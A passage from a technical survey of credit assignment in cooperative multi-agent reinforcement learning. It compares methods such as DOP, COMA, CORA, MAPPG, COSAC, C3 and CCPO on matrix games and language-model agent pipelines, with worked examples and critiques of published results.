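$$g_i = \sum_s w_s\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(h_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i, \qquad w_s = \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

Masking changes only the weights $w_s$, so it never reverses the gradient from a single sample, but it can reverse the total gradient because the agent uses the same network parameters in many situations.

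Suppose that raising a parameter increases $Q_i$ by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 1 in another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the total is 0.6 and the parameter goes up. If masking changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.5, the total is −0.3 and the parameter goes down. Drawing new links for every update does not remove this effect, because the average weights can still differ from the unmasked ones. Deterministic TAPE can therefore change what agents are trained to do, but it does so by changing which situations count most, not by training agents to benefit their teammates.

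### Leaving out rewards that teammates earn

*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) gives the exact error from ignoring rewards that teammates earn themselves. If agent $i$ leaves out the rewards of a set of teammates, its expected gradient is off by the sum of $\mathbb{E}[r_j\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i]$ over the teammates $j$ in that set. A term is zero when agent $i$ cannot affect $r_j$, which is why partial reward decoupling can drop that reward.

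When an agent only weakly affects a teammate's reward, leaving that reward out can make the gradient more accurate. The paper therefore overstates its case when it concludes that the most accurate gradient always includes exactly the agents whose rewards are affected. Suppose the teammate's reward should contribute 0.1 to the gradient, but its contribution has a variance of 1 per episode. Leaving it out causes a squared error of 0.01, while including it adds a variance of $1/N$ with $N$ episodes. If the noise is independent of the other terms, leaving the reward out is more accurate for any batch of fewer than 100 episodes. Partial sharing can therefore speed up learning even when its objective is slightly wrong. However, the error from omitting the reward persists over many updates, while the noise averages out.

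### CORA does change the gradient

The two-agent game shows how far CORA's division of the team advantage can shift the expected gradient. These are CORA's shares when both agents choose at random and the values are exact.

| A's action, B's action | Team advantage | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0, a_0$ | 2.75 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| $a_0, a_1$ | −3.25 | −1.125 | −2.125 |
| $a_1, a_0$ | −0.25 | −0.625 | 0.375 |
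| $a_1, a_1$ | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A's average update to $p$ is now 0.25, compared with a true slope of −0.5, and B's is 1.75, compared with a true slope of 2.5. CORA moves both agents toward $a_0$ from the start.

The difference comes from the two outcomes in which the agents' actions match. In both, the joint action is better than the agents' separate advantages would suggest, so CORA's constraints allow several divisions of credit, and its variance penalty selects equal shares. When both agents take $a_0$, equal shares give extra credit to A, whose action looks bad on average. When both take $a_1$, they give extra credit to B and take some from A. The net effect favors the best outcome in this game, but CORA's constraints do not guarantee this in other games. CORA helps here because it departs from the gradient of the team's return, not because it estimates that gradient more accurately.

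### Bias and variance compared

The table compares each method's expected gradient with the gradient of the team's expected return. For partial reward decoupling, it uses the agents' summed return instead.

| Method | Expected gradient preserved? | Source of bias | Effect on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOP | Yes, if the critic has converged for the current policies | Critic error, including values that lag behind the policies | Removes the noise from teammates' current actions |
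| COMA | Yes, with an exact critic that sees histories | Critic error, or a critic that sees only the state | Removes noise that does not depend on the agent's own action, but keeps the rest of the teammates' noise |
| TAPE, stochastic | Yes, under the same conditions as DOP | Same as DOP; links add none | Links add noise |
| TAPE, deterministic | Not in general | Masking changes the weights of different situations | Can rise or fall |
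| Partial reward decoupling | Yes, if each relevant set includes every teammate whose future reward the action affects | Wrongly omitted teammates | Usually falls as irrelevant rewards drop out |
| CORA | Not in general | The rule for dividing the team advantage, plus critic error and sampled coalitions | Lower than COMA's for A in the two-agent game (3.6 against 12.25); no general result |

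## Is miscoordination caused by noise or by misleading averages?

An agent that follows an accurate estimate of the team's gradient can still learn to avoid the action its team most needs. The gradient depends on each action's average result given what the teammates currently do, and that average may be low only because the teammates have not yet learned the actions that must accompany it.

The term "centralized-decentralized mismatch" covers both misleading averages and a noisy signal. More episodes or a better critic can reduce the noise, but more episodes don't raise an action's low average. DOP's critic removes the noise caused by teammates' current actions but still ranks each agent's actions by their true averages, so DOP favors the wrong action when that action has the higher average.

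DOP's three-agent test game was very noisy, but each agent's correct action was still slightly better on average. In the Climb Game, a wrong action is better on average.

### The Climb Game

In the Climb Game, which Lyu and colleagues used to compare critics, two agents each make one choice from three actions. The table shows the team reward for each pair of actions and the average reward for each action when the other agent chooses at random.

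| | Agent 2 takes $u_1$ | Agent 2 takes $u_2$ | Agent 2 takes $u_3$ | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes $u_1$** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent 1 takes $u_2$** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Agent 1 takes $u_3$** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The agents get the highest payoff, 11, when both take $u_1$. But agent 1's average payoff for $u_1$ is $(11-30+0)/3$, or about −6.3, while its average for $u_3$ is $(0+6+5)/3$, or about 3.7. In their text, Lyu and colleagues give agent 1's value for $u_3$ as 3.7 with an individual critic and 1.7 with a centralized one. It should be 3.7 with either critic, and 1.7 is agent 2's value.

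Both agents therefore learn to take $u_1$ less often, which makes it even less attractive to the other agent. This is action shadowing, also called relative overgeneralization. If agent 2 splits its other choices equally between $u_2$ and $u_3$, $u_1$ becomes agent 1's best action only when agent 2 takes $u_1$ more than 65 percent of the time.

The game is noisy as well. Against a random teammate, the reward for $u_1$ has a standard deviation of about 17. If agent 1 tries $u_1$ and $u_3$ once each, $u_1$ gets the higher reward a third of the time. If it tries each action 100 times, $u_1$ almost never has the higher average, so more data makes agent 1 choose the wrong action more consistently.

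A decomposed critic has the same effect. The weighted sum that best fits the rewards from random play assigns −9.2 to $(u_1,u_1)$ and 8.8 to $(u_3,u_3)$, although the actual rewards are 11 and 5.

Lyu and colleagues trained agents 50 times with each kind of critic. With both kinds, the agents converged to $(u_3,u_3)$, worth 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always found $(u_1,u_1)$, worth 11. A centralized critic can learn the value of $(u_1,u_1)$, but agent 1's updates average this value with those of the other outcomes.

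The outcome $(u_3,u_3)$ is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to $u_2$. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. Exact gradient steps would eventually lead to $(u_2,u_2)$, which is also suboptimal. The training runs probably slowed down or ended before they got there.

### An accurate critic with the wrong policy

Another matrix game shows even more clearly that miscoordination can occur without critic error. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a game that pays 15 if both agents take action A, −12 if only one does, and 10 if neither does. Against a random teammate, A earns −3 on average, while each of the other two actions earns 2.7.

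After 10,000 steps, COMA's critic estimated the value of the best outcome at 14.9, which is almost exactly right, yet both agents had stopped taking A. DOP's agents had also stopped taking A, although DOP's critic put the same outcome at −32.5. These figures come from the worst of five runs for each method. The agents behaved the same way with an accurate critic as with a very inaccurate one, as expected if misleading averages were causing the miscoordination.

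Noise, including the noise that TAPE's random links add, can occasionally push a team out of this trap by chance.

### Learning only from good results

Optimistic policy gradient changes the averages by discarding every update with a negative advantage:

$$A^{+} = \max(0, A).$$

If an agent plays its part in a good joint action and its teammate does not, the agent no longer learns to avoid its own action. If both play their parts, the agent learns from the success as usual.

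Suppose both agents in Lou and colleagues' two-agent game take $a_0$ with probability 0.3. The team's average reward is −0.87, and ordinary gradient steps lead to $(a_1,a_1)$, worth 0. Under the optimistic rule, only the two matching outcomes count, with advantages of 2.87 for $(a_0,a_0)$ and 0.87 for $(a_1,a_1)$. Each agent's average signal is then $0.3 \times 2.87 = 0.86$ for $a_0$ and $0.7 \times 0.87 = 0.61$ for $a_1$. Both agents therefore move toward $a_0$ and go on to reach $(a_0,a_0)$, worth 2.

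The rule is less decisive at the start of the Climb Game. With random policies, it reduces the lead of $u_3$ over $u_1$ for agent 1 from 10 to about 1.1 but does not reverse it.

Optimism needs no extra information or communication, but it biases learning toward risky actions. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always earns 0 and a gamble that earns 10 or −20 with equal probability, for an average of −5. If the advantage comes from sampled rewards, the optimistic rule still favors the gamble whatever the agent's current policy, because the update includes the wins and leaves out the losses.

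A centralized critic can reduce this bias. Its value for a joint action averages over randomness in the environment, so an agent that used this value instead of the sampled return would be optimistic only about its teammates' actions.

### Exaggerating the best joint value

Chen and colleagues' own method, multi-agent polarization policy gradient (MAPPG), keeps every joint action in the average but changes how much each one counts. It replaces the centralized critic's value with

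$$Q^{\text{pol}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^{\text{cur}})\,]\big),$$

where $a^{\text{cur}}$ combines each agent's currently most probable action, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ controls how far the formula stretches the differences. The exponential makes the best joint value stand out and squeezes all the poor ones toward zero, so a penalty of 30 counts little more than a penalty of 10.

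Each agent's part in the best joint action $a^*$ has the highest average if

$$\alpha > \frac{-\log \pi_{-i}(a^*_{-i}\mid s)}{Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a^{\text{second}})}.$$

The numerator grows as the teammates become less likely to play their parts in the best joint action, and the denominator is the gap between the best and second-best joint values. In the Climb Game, that gap is 4, so with random policies $\alpha$ must exceed $(\log 3)/4$, or about 0.27. With $\alpha = 0.3$, and leaving out the scaling, agent 1's averages become 9.4 for $u_1$, 3.1 for $u_2$ and 3.8 for $u_3$, so $u_1$, which looked bad before, now has the highest average.

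A larger team needs a larger $\alpha$. With the same gap of 4, ten agents that choose at random among three actions need an $\alpha$ of about 2.5. An agent's nine teammates would all choose their actions in the optimal joint action only once in 19,683 tries, so nearly all of the average would come from events that the agent hardly ever samples. MAPPG therefore corrects the average but adds noise.

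Chen and colleagues prove that MAPPG finds the best joint action, but only under strong conditions. The agents must see the full state, there must be a single best joint action, the joint values must stay fixed, and each agent must learn against its teammates' initial policies. In practice, MAPPG instead uses learned values and current policies. Because the exponential magnifies any overestimate in the learned values, MAPPG trains two critics, combines their estimates pessimistically and caps the result.

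In Chen and colleagues' matrix game, MAPPG was the only one of five methods whose agents favored A. MAPPG's agents took A with probability 0.4 and each other action with probability 0.3. The team earns 15 if they always choose their most probable action, but only 0.24 on average if they sample from those probabilities, compared with 10 for teams that never take A.

MAPPG also reached the higher peak in a continuous game where the rewards form a broad hill worth 0 at its top and a narrow peak worth 5. Three other methods climbed the hill instead, including MADDPG, even though it had estimated the rewards accurately. On eight StarCraft maps, MAPPG outperformed COMA, DOP and three other methods, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with MAPPO.

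Gambles become a problem again when some information is hidden from the agents, a case the proofs exclude. In the two-agent tiger problem, if both agents open the same door without listening, they earn 20 or −50 with equal probability. If the critic knows where the tiger is, the exponential gives the lucky guess more weight than the unlucky one, so guessing can look better than listening.

### When the averages favor neither action

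Some games are hard to coordinate even though no good action looks bad. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that they take the first action, the expected reward and its slopes are

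$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1-2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1-2p.$$

When both agents choose at random, both slopes are zero. But if agent 2 takes the first action slightly less than half the time, agent 1 learns to take it more, which pushes agent 2 further away from it. Fu and colleagues prove that agents with separate policies can reach an optimal outcome this way. Their proof relies on the randomness of sampled updates to move the agents off the balance point, so in this game noise allows the agents to coordinate.

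Agents that share one policy cannot solve the game, because if both take the first action with probability $p$, they choose different actions with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. One simple remedy is to share the parameters but give each agent its own identity as an input. This raised the median win rate from 35 to 89 percent on the StarCraft map with five marines against six, but made little difference on MMM2.

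Fu and colleagues also prove that value decomposition methods such as QMIX cannot represent the XOR game. These methods require each agent's individually best action to be part of every best joint action. If agent 1 values its first action more highly, the methods must assign a lower value to the equally good outcome in which agent 1 takes its second action. If neither agent prefers an action, they must assign all four outcomes the same value. The proof does not rule out DOP, because DOP uses decomposed values only to estimate the slopes, which a fully trained weighted sum gets right.

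### Responding to a teammate's choice

If agent 2 could see agent 1's action before choosing, it would not have to average over what agent 1 might do. Fu and colleagues build this into an autoregressive policy, in which the agents choose in order:

$$\pi(a_1,a_2) = \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid a_1).$$

In the Climb Game, agent 2 could learn to respond to $u_1$ with $u_1$, and to $u_2$ or $u_3$ with $u_2$. Agent 1's three actions would then be worth 11, 7 and 6, and action shadowing would disappear. However, agent 1 must keep trying $u_1$ until agent 2 has learned to respond with $u_1$.

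This remedy requires communication, because each agent has to know the earlier agents' actions before it chooses its own. Fu and colleagues also found that training is slower, especially in large teams. They recommend autoregressive policies mainly for learning varied behavior, and separate or identity-based policies for the highest reward. When four agents had to choose four different actions, autoregressive policies learned all 24 successful combinations, while independent policies learned only one. In a StarCraft battle, two marines with an autoregressive policy learned to attack alternately, so their enemy kept turning between them and never reached either.

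*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids the communication. Its agents also form a chain, but each one responds to the earlier agents' action probabilities instead of their actions. If all the agents see the same state, each can calculate these probabilities from copies of its teammates' policies. When agent 1's policy changes, agent 2's response changes with it, so agent 1's values take that response into account. Each agent has its own critic. The last critic in the chain learns from the team reward, and each of the others learns from the next agent's value.

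Matsunaga and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents earn 5 if they both choose A, 10 if they both choose B and 20 if they both choose C, and lose 20 if they choose differently. If both start by always taking A, agent 1 keeps A in the first round because agent 2 still responds to every choice with A, but agent 2 learns to match whatever agent 1 chooses. In the second round, agent 1 can therefore get 5, 10 or 20, and it switches to C. Ordinary independent learners that start with a 60 percent chance of taking A end up earning 5.

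The proof that this procedure finds the best joint policy assumes a table with an entry for every situation, which lets agent 2 correct its answer to C even though agent 1 never takes C. A neural network that learns from experience is trained only on the probabilities that agent 1's policy produces, so it may never learn the correct answer to C.

In a simulated warehouse, the PPO version of ACPO beat MAPPO on every task over ten runs, with the largest gaps in teams of 8 and 12 robots. A version with the extra inputs but no chained advantage did about as well as MAPPO, so the improvement came from the chained advantage. Because the chained advantage also divides credit among the agents, this result does not show that ACPO overcame action shadowing in the warehouse.

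ACPO agents evaluate their teammates' policies instead of communicating. In a team of 12, the last agent has to evaluate 11 other policies before its own, and the team makes 66 of these extra evaluations at every step. If the agents see different things, each must predict the others' action probabilities from its own history, so the calculation is only approximate.

### Guides and shared context

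Agents can also choose actions in sequence during training and independently afterwards. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) train a guide that uses all the agents' observations to pick their actions one at a time. Independent policies then learn to imitate the guide.

Imitation fails if the guide relies on coordination that independent agents cannot reproduce. In Li and colleagues' example, three agents must name integers that add up to 10. The guide has the first agent name 3 or 4 at random, the second name 3, and the third name whatever number brings the total to 10. If the agents imitate this independently, the first and third each name 3 or 4 at random, and the total is 10 only half the time. The method, MAGPO, therefore limits how far the guide may depart from the independent policies.

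Li and colleagues prove that the team's return improves from round to round if every agent sees the full state, but not that the team reaches the best outcome. With small steps, each agent still changes its policy according to the average value of its actions under its teammates' current policies, so action shadowing remains. Agents could escape it only through larger steps or the guide's coordinated exploration.

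On 32 of 43 tasks, each run ten times, MAGPO beat every other method designed for independent execution, including MAPPO. On 20 tasks, it beat every method tested, including those that keep central control after training. MAGPO needs no communication after training, but its results depend on the guide. On one navigation task with ten agents, a weak guide led to poor independent policies. A tight limit on the guide worked better in a number-adding task, while a looser one worked better in a warehouse task.

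In *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), agents share information and then act simultaneously. The method uses a graph with one node for each action available to each agent, and each node combines the action with that agent's observation. A learned attention mechanism passes information between the nodes and gives each agent a summary of how its actions fit with the others'.

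Gupta and colleagues motivate their design with an example of five drones, of which exactly two must climb. If every drone climbs with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.6 percent of the time, when that probability is 0.4. This limit applies only when all the drones use the same probability, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a limit on independent policies. If two designated drones always climb and the others never do, the team always succeeds. Sharing information matters when the right pair depends on what the drones observe.

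Gupta and colleagues report success rates of 80 to 95 percent on coordination tasks with partial observability and penalties, compared with 10 to 25 percent for other methods. Their agents can use teammates' observations when they act, which makes the task easier than it is for agents limited to their own. The version they tested also learns action values rather than using a policy gradient. In the Climb Game, there is nothing to observe, so the shared information would never vary and the agents would again choose independently.

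### Learning to leave the key

Cooperation is also hard to learn when agents cannot see that a teammate has helped them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a grid world in which two agents each have a locked door but share one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 when both doors are open. To earn this shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Agents see only a three-by-three area, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its teammate left it there.

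Dropping the key earns no reward unless the teammate has learned to find it and open the other door. An agent that drops the key too early can also lose its own reward. The average value of dropping the key is therefore low early in training, like that of $u_1$ in the Climb Game, although dropping the key carries no large penalty.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine methods, including COMA, MAPPO, independent PPO, QMIX and plain policy gradient, using ten seeds for each. With every method, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than random agents. COMA and QMIX agents largely stopped opening even their own doors. MAPPO agents opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Adding inputs that showed whether an agent held the key and whether it had opened its door did not raise success above the random level for any of the four methods tested with them.

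Plain policy gradient agents succeeded much more often than random ones once their input included their own last action. Their networks had memory, so the agents could then keep track of having dropped the key. Without that record, an agent might pick the key up again. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, but the other methods still failed with the same input. The successful agents had no centralized critic. The 2025 version of the study calls them REINFORCE agents, a name for policy gradient learners that use sampled returns. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards describe them as actor-critic agents.

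Even these agents' success varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the teammate's changing policy, which affects the reward for dropping the key. They correct each agent's gradient with a second-derivative term meant to account for how the two agents' learning interacts. A "self-correction" version uses only the agent's own parameters, so it needs no access to the teammate's policy.

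Over 26,000 episodes, agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the corrections. The original correction reduced the variation in success a little, and the self-correction reduced it most. A bonus for random behavior reduced the variation only early in training.

The derivation of the correction wrongly replaces the average of the product of $\nabla \log \pi$ and the value with the product of their averages. Because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero, this step would make the whole gradient for the joint reward vanish. The experiments suggest that the correction stabilizes learning, but the derivation does not explain why. The method also needs separate individual and collective rewards, which tasks with a single team reward lack.

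## What sequential and language-model teams show

Most of the results so far assume that agents choose their actions at the same time. In a pipeline of language models, one agent might write a plan, the next write a program from it, and a third check the program. Each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote, and the team receives one reward for the final product, so an earlier agent affects the reward partly by changing what its teammates do next.

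As in an autoregressive policy, each agent's action probabilities depend on the earlier actions:

$$\pi(a) = \prod_k \pi_k(a_k \mid a_{<k}),$$

where $a_{<k}$ means the actions of all the agents before agent $k$. Training every agent on the team reward still gives the right gradient on average. However, agent $k$ can no longer ignore a later teammate's term in a decomposed team value. The term doesn't contain $a_k$, but the teammate's choice depends on $a_k$, so the term is not a baseline. Earlier teammates have already acted, so agent $k$ can still ignore their terms.

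Suppose a planner chooses between a simple and an ambitious plan, and a coder always follows the plan. An ambitious plan adds 1 to the reward, a simple program adds 3, and the other choices add nothing, so the simple plan earns 3 and the ambitious plan earns 1. COMA would hold the coder's action fixed. After a simple plan and a simple program, it would compare the reward of 3 with the 4 that an ambitious plan would have earned with the same program. If the planner chooses each plan with equal probability, its signal is $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$, which pushes it toward the worse plan.

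### Sequential aristocrat utility

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, adapt aristocrat utility to this setting by holding only the earlier agents' actions fixed. They consider signals of the form $R - b_k(a_{<k})$, average each over the later agents' responses, and look for the baseline that makes the expected square smallest. The answer is the mean reward given the earlier actions, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{<k}]$. The resulting credit for agent $k$ is

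$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{\le k}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{<k}].$$

This is the change in the team's expected reward when agent $k$ acts, including any change in what later agents do. In the example, the simple plan gets a credit of $3 - 2 = 1$, and the coder gets 0 because it always follows the plan. The first term of each agent's credit cancels the second term of the next agent's, so the credits add up to the team advantage.

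### Direct and indirect effects

COSAC, the method that estimates this credit, first fits a sum of one term per agent to the rewards in a batch of runs:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \sum_n \Big(r_n - \sum_k \varphi_k(a_k^{n})\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k,x} \varphi_k(x)^2.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values. Without the penalty, the fit would have no unique solution, because adding a constant to one agent's terms and subtracting it from another's leaves every sum unchanged. The fit has an exact formula, so COSAC does not need to train a critic.

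With this model, the earlier agents' terms cancel and the credit splits into two parts:

$$A_k = \underbrace{\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_k \mid a_{<k}]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi_j \mid a_{\le k}] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_j \mid a_{<k}]\big)}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

For the simple plan, the direct effect is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and the indirect effect is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$.

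If later agents cannot respond to earlier actions, $\pi_j(a_j \mid a_{<j})$ is just $\pi_j(a_j)$. Both expectations in the indirect effect then equal $\sum_x \pi_j(x)\varphi_j(x)$, so the indirect effect is zero, leaving only the direct effect, which has the same form as DOP's signal minus its average. In the example, if the coder follows the plan with probability $c$, the indirect effect of the simple plan is $3c - 1.5$. It is zero at $c = 0.5$, when the plan has no influence on the program. The planner's total credit for the simple plan is $3c - 2$, so the simple plan is better only if the coder follows plans more than two thirds of the time.

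To estimate the indirect effect, COSAC keeps the recorded actions up to agent $k$, has the later agents generate several new continuations, and scores these with the fitted model. This takes extra computation but no extra reward evaluations. COSAC updates the agents from first to last, so when it updates agent $k$, the later agents still have the policies they used to collect the batch.

### Tests with known credit

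Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC with three other methods that have no critic. Two build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. MA-GRPO gives every agent in a run the same result. HA-GRPO also reweights each run to correct for changes in the earlier agents' policies, and these weights multiply along the chain of agents. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, C3, which replaces one agent's action and reruns the later agents to measure the resulting reward.

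The first tests used a one-step game in which each agent chose among four actions after seeing the earlier choices. Deshmukh and colleagues knew the reward formula, so they could calculate the exact credit. With 16 agents and additive rewards, COSAC's mean squared error was about 1/30 of MA-GRPO's, 1/46 of HA-GRPO's and half of C3's.

Teams were then trained with the same number of reward evaluations for each method. The table gives average regret, a measure of lost reward, across different strengths of interaction between agents.

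| Agents | COSAC | MA-GRPO | HA-GRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 |

With ten agents, COSAC's error was far lower than MA-GRPO's, but its regret was only 18 percent lower. Much of MA-GRPO's error is noise from teammates, which averages out over many updates. C3 had the second most accurate credit but the highest regret, because its replays used up reward evaluations and left it with fewer policy updates.

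Removing the indirect effect made little difference when agents had no systematic tendency to copy the agent before them. The full method was clearly better only when agents almost always copied. The tendency to copy was much weaker in the comparison above, so the indirect effect may explain little of COSAC's lead there.

### When a sum is not enough

The additive model can fail badly when a later agent should adapt to an earlier one. In a sequential XOR game, two agents choose numbers from a set of four, and the team earns 1 if the sum is even and loses 1 if it is odd. The second agent sees the first number, so it can always make the sum even. But an additive model ranks the second agent's actions in the same order whatever the first agent did, so the second agent cannot learn to adapt from it. DOP's weighted sum avoids this problem because simultaneous agents cannot adapt to each other's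 choices.

Deshmukh and colleagues added a term to COSAC for every pair of actions. This reduced the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64 and regret from 0.144 to 0.084. MA-GRPO, which uses a shared reward, had a regret of 0.104, so COSAC did better than a shared reward only with the pairwise terms. When the rewards were additive, the extra terms raised regret from 0.160 to 0.183. Larger teams also need many more pairwise terms. Ten agents with four actions each have 40 individual terms and 720 pairwise ones.

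### COSAC with language models

In the science test, four small language models answered a multiple-choice question in turn, each reading the earlier answers and reasons. Under the consensus reward, the team earned the fraction of agents that gave the most common answer, if that answer was correct. Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret as 1 minus the average reward over training. COSAC's regret was 0.279, 17 percent lower than MA-GRPO's 0.337.

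In one run, four agents had to say which material would spread out to fill a larger container. The first and last agents correctly chose air, and the other two chose water. MA-GRPO gave all four agents the same signal, −0.016, while COSAC gave the correct agents 0.040 and 0.138 and the other two −0.109 each.

The test covered ten questions, and each team trained on a single question for 25 rounds. It therefore measures how quickly a team learns one answer, not whether the team gets better at science. When the reward was the share of correct agents, COSAC's average reward over training was only slightly higher than MA-GRPO's (0.757 against 0.738), and MA-GRPO's final reward was higher.

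In the coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked in turn on short Python tasks, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. COSAC needs a limited set of actions, so it grouped the agents' texts by similarity and fitted terms for the groups and for pairs of groups. Its regret was 0.052, 61 percent lower than MA-GRPO's 0.133.

One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81 percent of the gain. Without it, the reduction was 24 percent, and COSAC won three of the other nine tasks, tied two and lost four. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.051, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC also used four times MA-GRPO's learning rate, to make up for its smaller signals. If the optimizer was AdamW, as in the science test, it would already have rescaled those signals, so COSAC may have learned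 faster partly because it took larger steps.

### Replacing a message

A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to average over them all as COMA does, so C3 samples a few. It returns to the point where an agent wrote its message, inserts an alternative, and lets the later agents finish the task. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. This credit estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, which is easier to ensure for text than for a physical environment.

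Chen and colleagues tested how accurately C3 assigns credit in a two-agent team that solves math problems. With four replays per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh replays. Two independent sets of 16 replays had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation it could reach. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, which is consistent with the large critic errors that Moghaddasi found in the wildfire task.

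Two-agent teams trained with C3 also did well, averaging 82.8 percent over five runs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 74.5 percent for MA-GRPO and 69.3 percent for MAPPO. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and MA-GRPO both scored 93.4 percent. All three methods used eight attempts per problem. C3 divided them into two plans with four solutions each, so each plan's score was an average over four solutions.

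The first agent's messages are harder to rank reliably in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the replays of the first agent's message into two halves and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. Noise roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the true differences between alternatives almost disappeared, so the first agent's choice of message hardly mattered in the ten-agent chain.

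### Removing a message

Counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO) asks what would have happened without an agent's contribution. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, test it on a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. For each run, the Solver also answers the problem alone. The Thinker's credit is

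$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The solo answer does not depend on the Thinker's message, so using $R_{\text{solo}}$ as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that it lowers the variance only if $R_{\text{solo}}$ is closer to the best baseline than zero is, measured by a weighted average of squared distances. They do not assume that this condition always holds.

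Suppose the team solves a problem 60 percent of the time and the Solver alone solves it 50 percent of the time. If the size of the gradient direction is unrelated to the reward, the noise depends on the average square of the signal, which is 0.60 for the shared reward and 0.50 for $\Delta$, so CCPO helps a little. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average. With enough runs per problem, this lowers the average square to 0.24 for the shared reward but only to 0.49 for $\Delta$, because the solo answer is sampled independently of the joint run. CCPO therefore loses its noise advantage in this example once both signals go through GRPO. CCPO also reshapes and rescales $\Delta$, which the theorem does not cover.

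The table compares accuracy with the shared reward and with CCPO, both trained with GRPO. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

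CCPO improved MATH500 accuracy for all four models, but by at most 2.2 points. Each figure comes from one training run and has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of test problems alone. With a different optimizer, CCPO lowered another model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. CCPO also required extra answers and changed the Solver's training to use a mixture of joint and solo scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Thinker's credit.

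### A shared reward in radiology

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) found that a shared reward worked better. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their descriptions into a report. The reward measures how well the report matches a radiologist's findings and wording.

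In the counterfactual version, the fourth agent writes the report again without one region's description, and the agent for that region receives the difference in reward. The fourth agent keeps the full team reward. The table gives three measures of clinical accuracy on the main dataset.

| Training | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
| Counterfactual reward | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 |
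| One agent alone | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 |

The shared reward did better on all seven measures the study used, on both this dataset and a second one. Baba and colleagues suggest that the fourth agent had not learned to work with a missing description, and that it could partly compensate for the gap. They conclude that a shared reward is enough for short, structured workflows.

An unusual input does not by itself bias the regional agents' updates, because the second report does not contain the removed description and its reward is still a valid baseline. But if the fourth agent compensates well, the true difference in reward is small, and random variation between the two reports can hide it. The training method then divides each signal by its spread within the group, which enlarges small, noisy differences.

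### Why the results disagree

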